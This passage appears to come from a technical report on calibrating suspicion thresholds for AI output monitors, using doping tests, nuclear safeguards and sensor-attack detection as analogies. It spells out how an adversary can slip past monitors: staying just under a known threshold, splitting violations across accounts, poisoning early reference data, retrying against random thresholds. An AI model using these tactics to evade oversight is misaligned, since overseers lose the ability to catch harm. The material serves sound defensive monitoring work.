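| Total loss | 181.86 | 138.88 |

The fixed threshold had a delay of six hours all day. The varying threshold had a delay of 23 hours until hour 11, one hour for hours 12 to 15, and three hours from hour 17. Its combined loss from false alarms and threshold changes was slightly higher, but it reduced damage by 60, so the total loss fell by 24%. The advantage shrank as the penalty for each threshold change rose, and at a penalty of 45 or more, a fixed threshold was best.

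Varying the threshold is safer in the water network than it would be for an AI monitor, for two reasons. In the model by Ghafouri and colleagues, an attack continues until the detector catches it, so one that starts in a lenient hour may still be under way when the strict hours begin. An AI system can do its harm in a single output, without ever being checked against the strict threshold. The water network's attacker also can't make the detector apply the midnight threshold at midday, whereas a user may be able to disguise one task as another.

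In the normal example with reliable labels, the best split of the budget depends on the stakes. Suppose office work and security research have equal traffic, and a unit of harm in security research counts double. With a 1% budget for each task, the worst expected loss is 2.53 in security research and 1.26 in office work, so an adversary who wants to do the most damage chooses security research. The operator can lower the worst loss by moving budget from office work to security research until the two losses are equal. At that point, the budgets are about 1.98% for security research and 0.02% for office work, and the loss is about 2.17 in either task.

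Moving the budget reduces the worst loss by 14% but raises the loss in office work by more than 70%. If a unit of harm in security research counts the same as one in office work, the move raises the worst loss from 1.26 to about 2.17. The move helps only if a unit of harm in security research counts more than about 1.7 times as much as one in office work.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one threshold for everyone and a separate threshold for each group. It estimates each group's threshold from the group's own scores, then pulls that estimate toward the average of all groups, most strongly where the group has little data. *Evaluating screening approaches for hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a version that uses a patient's blood level of a protein called AFP to help detect liver cancer. The method, from McIntosh and Urban, assumes that a healthy patient's results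 are normally distributed around a personal mean, and that these means are normally distributed around the population mean.

The same model works for tasks. Let μ be the average honest mean across tasks, τ the standard deviation of those means, and σ the standard deviation of honest scores within a task. After n honest outputs with an average of ȳ, the weight on the task's own data is

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

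and the 1% threshold is

μ + B(ȳ − μ) + 2.33 × √(σ² + (1 − B)τ²)

With no data from the task, B is 0 and the threshold depends only on other tasks. As n grows, B approaches 1 and the threshold approaches the one the task's own data would give. The square root is larger when the task has little data, because its true mean is less certain.

Suppose μ, τ and σ are all 1 and a new task has an honest mean of 0. If its sample average matches that mean, the threshold changes as follows:

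| Honest outputs from the task | Threshold | Detection, harmful mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.29 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.75 | 60% |
| 20 | 2.43 | 72% |
| Very many | 2.33 | 75% |

Four honest outputs give useful protection in a task where a Mondrian threshold would need 99. This method needs fewer outputs because it makes assumptions about how honest scores are distributed and how tasks vary. If honest scores have a long upper tail, or the new task is unlike the ones the operator has seen, the false-positive rate can be far from 1%. For example, a task with an honest mean of 3 would start with the same threshold of 4.29 and a false-positive rate of about 10%.

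Partial pooling is also easy to contaminate while data are scarce. If one of the four outputs is harmful and scores 5 instead of 0, the threshold rises from 2.75 to 3.75 and detection falls from 60% to 23%. An adversary who uses a new task first may therefore raise its threshold.

### Individual limits in doping tests

Sports drug testers have replaced a single population limit for testosterone with a separate limit for each athlete. The body makes testosterone naturally, so finding it in urine doesn't prove doping. Laboratories measure the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a related steroid. The ratio is about 1 in a typical athlete, and taking testosterone usually raises it.

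Authorities originally treated a ratio above 6 as suspicious. According to *Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs Do Not Influence the Urinary Testosterone/Epitestosterone Glucuronide Ratio*, they lowered the limit to 4 in 2004 after studies found that Asian people excrete little testosterone and so have low ratios, which can hide doping. The lower limit catches more doping but flags more people with naturally high ratios. In 2011, high ratios made up 60% of laboratories' reports involving anabolic substances, but only 10% of those reports were adverse findings.

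Much of the variation comes from a gene, UGT2B17, that helps the body excrete testosterone in urine. *UGT2B17 Genotype and the Pharmacokinetic Serum Profile of Testosterone during Substitution Therapy* reports that 67% of people in a Korean population have no working copy, compared with 77% in a Chinese population and 9% in Swedish and Danish populations. A limit that suits Swedish athletes would therefore give much weaker protection against doping by Korean athletes.

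In a trial described in Karolinska Institutet's *Androgen metabolism and doping tests* (2021), 55 healthy men received one injection of 500 mg of testosterone, and researchers tested their urine over 15 days. Of the men without the gene, 40% never reached a ratio of 4. The researchers then applied a limit of 1 to all the men without the gene and 6 to the rest. Detection rose substantially among the men without the gene, and the false positives among the others disappeared.

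These limits are like separate thresholds for two tasks, with a genetic test result as the label. An athlete can't easily change that label, but a person's ratio depends on much besides one gene. *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring* points out that a population range can miss a meaningful change when people differ from each other much more than each person varies over time. One man's ratio varies by only about 16% between samples. If his average is 1, a rise to 2 is far outside his usual range but only half the population limit.

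The Athlete Biological Passport, which anti-doping authorities have applied to steroids since 2014, sets individual limits by a form of partial pooling. *Statistical Discrimination of Urinary Steroid Biomarkers in the Athlete Biological Passport* describes a model that starts from population data and adapts each athlete's upper and lower limits as more samples arrive. According to *Urinary Steroid Profile in Elite Female Athletes in Relation to Serum Androgens*, the passport tracks five steroid ratios, and a result outside the limits can lead to a more expensive test of whether the testosterone came from outside the body.

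In the trial reported in *Changes in Blood Parameters After Intramuscular Testosterone Ester Injections*, 19 men received two injections of either 250 mg of a testosterone mixture or a placebo. The steroid passport flagged every man who had received testosterone, and a separate passport based on blood cells flagged six of nine.

Individual limits are less reliable at detecting smaller doses. After an injection of 125 mg, they flagged all the men with the gene but missed about one in eight of those without it. After a dose of testosterone gel, the testosterone ratio stayed above the individual limit for about a day in half the men and for less time in the others, so a later sample could miss the dose. Tracking the other ratios extended the detection period to at least two days for half the men.

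The limits also depend on honest early samples. *Substantial advantage of a combined Bayesian and genotyping approach* (2009) reanalysed the 55-man trial with individual limits and found that adding the genetic result lowered the limit for every man without the gene. Without that result, it may be impossible to tell whether a low first ratio comes from a clean athlete or from one who lacks the gene and is already doping. In the second case, the passport would treat the doped level as normal, much as a monitor does when its reference set includes harmful outputs.

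Women are harder to monitor than men because their steroid levels vary more over the day and the year. German Sport University Cologne's *Testosterone detection in human serum* (2024) reports that the passport added blood measurements of testosterone in 2023, which help detect low doses, especially in women. In one elite athlete, a blood test proved testosterone doping that repeated urine tests had not detected.

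## Checks that reach outputs below the threshold

Updating a threshold or setting one for each task changes the cutoff, but outputs below it still pass without a check. An operator can use part of the false-positive budget to reach these outputs by auditing some at random, making the threshold unpredictable, or adding up the scores of many outputs from one source.

### Random audits

Suppose an operator with a 1% budget flags only the top 0.8% of honest outputs and audits a random 0.2% of everything below the threshold. If audits always recognise harm, each harmful output below the threshold has a 0.2% chance of discovery, whatever its score. For n such outputs, the chance of finding at least one is

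1 − 0.998ⁿ

The chance that audits detect at least one harmful output is 0.2% if there is a single such output, 18% if there are 100 and 63% if there are 500. If audits recognise only half of the harmful outputs they examine, the chance for 500 falls to 39%.

To make room for the audits, the monitor has to raise its threshold in the normal example from 2.33 to 2.41. It then flags 72% of harmful outputs with a mean score of 3, down from 75%, and an adversary who knows the threshold can expect to get a harm of 1.32 past it, up from 1.26.

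Random audits add little against harmful acts whose scores are distributed like those of honest outputs, because the threshold already flags 0.8% of those acts. They help most against acts that reliably score low. For example, Feng and colleagues' guard missed almost all of 1,998 insecure-code conversations, and a random audit of 0.2% of those conversations would find about four.

Deterring a single act of this kind is much harder. By the inspection-game formula given earlier, a 0.2% audit deters it only if the penalty is more than 499 times the gain. An adversary that has to repeat the act is easier to stop, because an audit catches it after about 500 acts on average, and the operator can then cut off its access.

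### What a random sample shows about misses and drift

Random audits also let an operator estimate how much harm the threshold misses, which can't be done from flagged outputs alone. Suppose an operator audits 2,000 of a million unflagged outputs and finds two harmful ones. The best estimate is that 1,000 harmful outputs passed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 120 to 3,600. If the flagged outputs from the same period included 500 harmful ones, the estimated detection rate is a third, with an interval of 12% to 80%. Even if the audit found no harmful outputs, there could still be about 1,500 in the million.

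False positives can account for most of such an estimate. An auditor who wrongly labels one in 1,000 honest outputs as harmful would report about two harmful outputs in 2,000 audits even if every output were honest, so each output reported as harmful needs a second review.

The operator can audit outputs just below the threshold more often, as long as every output keeps some chance of selection. Instead of auditing 0.2% of all unflagged outputs, the operator could use the same effort to audit 1% of the highest-scoring tenth and 0.11% of the rest. When estimating the total number of bad outputs, each one found in the top tenth then counts as 100, and each one found elsewhere counts as 900. This catches more bad outputs that score just below the threshold, but it nearly halves the chance of catching acts that reliably score low.

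The same sample helps detect drift. If honest scores fall by 0.5, the average of 2,000 audited scores falls by about 20 times its standard error. The operator could calculate that average without audits, but needs them to tell whether the honest outputs changed or the share of harmful ones did. Together with audited false alarms, the sample can also serve as a current reference for updating the threshold.

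Nuclear inspectors use sampling in a similar way. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, explains that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors re-measure a sample of the items a plant operator has declared. They investigate when the two measurements differ by more than a limit, often three standard deviations. This limit has the same small-sample problem as a suspicion threshold. In one case, with ten pairs of measurements from each of three past inspections, the textbook limit for a 5% false-alarm rate had only a 38% chance of keeping the rate that low. Raising that chance to 99% meant increasing the limit from 1.65 to 2.94 standard deviations.

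### Randomised thresholds

If the operator picks the threshold at random and keeps the current value secret, an adversary that can predict its suspicion score can no longer safely aim just below the threshold. It has to choose between a small gain that will almost always go unflagged and a larger one that may be flagged.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) models a game between an attacker who falsifies a plant's sensor readings and a defender who draws a new detection threshold each period. The attacker knows the possible thresholds and how often the defender uses each, but not the current one. The attacker gains nothing if the detector raises an alarm. The defender's loss is the attacker's gain plus a penalty for false alarms.

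Number the thresholds from lowest to highest, and let Iⱼ be the most an attacker can gain without crossing threshold j. If the defender knows the attacker's goal and i is the lowest threshold worth using, the defender's best mix satisfies

P(threshold is j or higher) = Iᵢ / Iⱼ

An attack worth Iⱼ escapes with this probability, so its expected gain is Iᵢ for every j from i upward. The attacker can't expect to gain more than it would against the lowest threshold in the mix, even though the defender often uses higher ones.

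In an example with four water tanks, the team considered six thresholds, with mean times between false alarms from ten steps to a million. The defender never used the lowest, because its false alarms cost more than it could save. The best mix of the other five was as follows, with the attacker's gain at the lowest of them set to 1:

| Steps between false alarms | How often the defender uses it | Largest gain that escapes it | Chance that this attack escapes |
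|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 2.5 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 33% | 3.0 | 33% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives an expected gain of 1 in every row. The mix causes a false alarm about once every 285 steps, while a fixed threshold that limited the attacker to the same gain would cause one every 100. A fixed threshold with one false alarm every 285 steps would let the attacker gain about 1.23. Randomising therefore reduces the expected gain by nearly a fifth at the same false alarm rate, though a lucky attacker can still gain 3.

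Randomising the threshold doesn't always help. If the false alarms avoided by moving from the second-highest threshold to the highest matter more than the expected damage from an attack that stays just below the highest, the defender should always use the highest. The best mix of thresholds also depends on what the defender thinks the attacker wants. When all four tanks were equally likely targets, the best mix no longer included the threshold with a false alarm every 100 steps, and the defender used the highest threshold half the time. When the two tanks where an attack could do the most damage were much more likely targets, the mix included the lower threshold again.

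The same rule can be applied to a monitor whose scores an adversary can predict. Suppose an act of harm h always scores h, and honest scores follow the standard normal distribution. A fixed threshold with a 1% false-positive rate lets through harms of up to 2.33. The operator could instead draw the threshold at random between 1.61 and 4, with a probability of 1.61/t that it is at least t, so that it equals 4 about 40% of the time. The expected undetected harm of any act is then at most 1.61. The false-positive rate still averages 1%, ranging from 5.4% at the lowest threshold to 0.003% at the highest.

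This mix does worse than a fixed threshold if the adversary's scores are noisy. With a standard deviation of 1, as in the original normal example, the adversary can expect to get about 1.65 units of harm past the random threshold, compared with 1.26 past the fixed one. The random threshold catches 47% of harmful outputs with a mean score of 3, down from 75% with the fixed one. Noise already makes it risky for the adversary to aim below the fixed threshold, so randomizing mainly adds high thresholds that miss outputs the fixed one would have flagged.

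Umsonst and colleagues assume that the attacker finishes before the threshold changes and can't observe its current value. Operators of AI monitors can change a threshold much more easily than a plant operator can, but many of them block flagged outputs, which lets the adversary learn something about the threshold. Drawing a new threshold for every attempt also helps an adversary who retries. An output that scores just under 4 has a 40% chance of escaping on one attempt, but a 92% chance of escaping at least once in five. The operator therefore has to count repeated attempts by the same source and stop them early.

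### Adding up scores

A harmful campaign may consist of many small acts, none of which scores high. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) cites a demonstration in which researchers slowly moved a yacht off its route with false GPS positions, each of which could pass as ordinary error.

Suppose each violation raises the average score by 0.5 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 1% of honest outputs then flags a single violation 3.4% of the time. The sum of 50 violations' scores has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 7.1. A threshold of 16.4 flags 1% of honest sums and catches 89% of series of 50 violations. If an auditor reads all 50 outputs after an alarm, reviewing 1% of honest series takes the same effort as reviewing 1% of honest outputs.

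The single-output threshold would also flag at least one of the 50 violations 82% of the time. If the auditor can recognise a violation from the flagged output alone, the sum adds little. The sum matters when each violation looks like an ordinary mistake, because the single-output threshold also flags at least one output in 39% of honest series. Raising that threshold until only 1% of honest series trigger a flag reduces the share of harmful series it catches to 6%.

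A fixed sum works best when the violations fill the whole window. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, doesn't need to know when they began. Let xₜ be the score of output t, scaled so that honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Starting from C₀ = 0, the monitor calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.25, scores of 0.9, −1.1 and 1.4 take the sum to 0.65, then 0, then 1.15. Honest scores pull the sum back toward zero, while violations that raise the average score by more than k push it up.

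The best k is half the rise the operator wants to detect. For a rise of 0.5, k is 0.25, and by a standard approximation, h = 11.7 gives one false alarm in about 5,000 honest outputs. The test catches a steady series of violations after 44 outputs on average. A threshold on single scores with equally rare false alarms would take about 840 outputs. Choosing k still requires a guess about the harmful scores, and *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) treats that guess as the main difficulty in using CUSUM.

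After an alarm, the last time the cumulative sum was at zero gives an estimate of when the change began. In an example in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017), the alarm came at observation 235, and the sum was last at zero at observation 214. If these observations were model outputs, an operator could start by auditing the 21 outputs from 215 to 235.

Bonczek and colleagues' monitor uses ranks to avoid assuming that errors are normally distributed. It ranks a window of recent prediction errors by size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative errors separately. In a window of 20, each total averages 105, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm if either total falls outside roughly 36 to 174. This catches a small bias that always points the same way. A second test counts how often the errors switch between rising and falling, to catch artificial patterns whose positive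 and negative ranks balance. Neither test limits the size of a single error, so the team combines them with an ordinary threshold. The rank test also assumes that honest errors are symmetric around zero, which an operator would have to check before using it on suspicion scores.

### Nuclear material accountancy

Plants that handle plutonium have used cumulative tests for decades to detect diversion, the removal of material for weapons or other unauthorised uses. For each period, the operator calculates a material balance:

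balance = opening stock + material in − material out − closing stock

Even when nobody has taken anything, measurement error makes the balance vary around zero with a standard deviation σ. Inspectors treat a large positive balance as a possible loss. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm limit is 1.65σ, so a loss has to reach 3.3σ for the test to detect it 95% of the time. Burr and colleagues give 8 kg of plutonium as a common detection goal. Meeting it requires a σ of about 2.4 kg or less.

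How often to test depends on how the material leaves. Suppose each monthly balance has an independent error of 1 kg, and the operator allows a 5% chance of a false alarm per year:

| Diversion of 8 kg | One test on the yearly total | Twelve monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the year | 75% | 26% |
| All in one month | 75% | Almost 100% |

Monthly tests also reveal an abrupt loss within weeks instead of at the end of the year. Burr and colleagues suggest running two of Page's tests together, one with a large k and a small h for abrupt losses, and one with a small k and a large h for protracted ones. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) had already compared Page's test with other sequential tests on the expected time to detect a loss and the chance of detecting an abrupt one.

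Real balances are correlated. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so an error in measuring that stock that makes one balance too high makes the next too low. But a badly calibrated instrument pushes every balance in the same direction. The usual remedy is to predict each balance from the earlier ones and test only the remaining difference. Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, applied a joint CUSUM to such differences to look for protracted diversion.

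Cipiti, Durán and colleagues (2011), in *Fully Integrated Safeguards and Security for Reprocessing Plant Monitoring*, tried Page's test on a simulated plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. The abrupt diversion removed 8 kg over 300 hours. The team wanted an alarm before 4 kg was gone, and the test raised one about 25 hours after the diversion started, when less than 1 kg was gone. The test also detected a protracted diversion that took 0.1% of the solution from another tank over 1,600 hours, but only after the team had retuned the test's parameters, h and k, for that part of the plant.

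The simulation made the task easier by holding each instrument's systematic error constant, so the monitor could learn the resulting bias during an initial period and subtract it. Real instruments drift and need recalibration. The monitor would also treat a diversion already under way during the initial period as part of the bias, just as harmful outputs become part of a contaminated reference.

Losses are also harder to detect at large plants because measurement errors grow with the amount of material. Burr and colleagues write that these plants typically can't achieve 95% detection of an 8 kg loss over a year. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller concluded that the IAEA couldn't meet its detection goals at such plants. Even where a yearly test works, a thief can lower the chance of detection by taking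 half the material in one year and half in the next. In the example above, the chance that at least one yearly test detects the loss falls from 75% to 53%.

### Limits of summed scores for AI monitors

Inspectors at a nuclear plant know which measurements belong together because the plant is fenced, but the operator of an AI monitor has to decide which outputs come from one source. A test on the sum flags a single account with all 50 violations 89% of the time, but if the violations are split evenly across five accounts, it flags each account only 23% of the time. Mixing violations with honest work also makes them harder to detect. If the single account also produces 450 honest outputs, a test on all 500 flags it 11% of the time.

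A more serious problem is that honest scores from one source, such as a security researcher, tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between any two honest scores from the same source is 0.1, the sum of 50 scores has a standard deviation of 17.2 instead of 7.1. The original limit of 16.4 then flags 17% of honest sources. Raising the limit so that it again flags only 1% of them cuts detection from 89% to 19%, and adding more outputs can't raise detection above 23%. The operator can compare each source with its own past, but a source that has been harmful from the start will look normal.

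A summed test also accumulates drift in the scores. If all honest scores rise by 0.1, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.3% for a single-output threshold and to 5.3% for the 50-output test. If all scores fall by 0.1, the 50-output test's detection rate for the harmful series drops from 89% to 69%. Operators therefore need to recalibrate a summed test after changes they could ignore with a single-output threshold.

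Summing scores over 50 outputs, instead of the ten in the earlier example, lowers the chance of catching one decisive act with a mean score of 3 from 8% to 3%. Evidence also takes time to build up, so most of a series may have done its harm before the alarm. CUSUM is most useful when the damage comes from the total, as with a slow data leak, and the operator can still stop the remaining outputs.

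### Which adversary each check stops

The next table shows the chance of catching each of four adversaries in the normal example. Random audits get 0.2% and every other method gets a full 1%. The 50 small acts each look innocent alone, so an auditor can recognise them only as a series.

| Adversary | Fixed threshold | Random audits | Randomised threshold | Sum of 50 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
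| One act with a noisy score averaging 3 | 75% | 0.2% | 47% | 3% |
| One act that always scores 2.3 | 0% | 0.2% | 30% | 2% |
| 500 acts that always score 0 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 small acts with an average score of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |

A randomised threshold stops an adversary who can place its score just under a known threshold, but it never flags outputs that score below its lowest value. Random audits can select outputs with any score, and they stop an adversary who has to act many times. Adding up the scores of all outputs from the same identity stops an adversary who uses one identity and leaves a little evidence with each act.

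The operator has to divide one budget among these checks. If it gives 0.5% to a fixed threshold, 0.3% to the summed test and 0.2% to random audits, detection of the noisy act falls from 75% to 66%, and the summed test catches the 50 small acts 78% of the time. The audits work as before, but an adversary that can do all its damage in one act that always scores 0 has only a 0.2% chance of getting caught.
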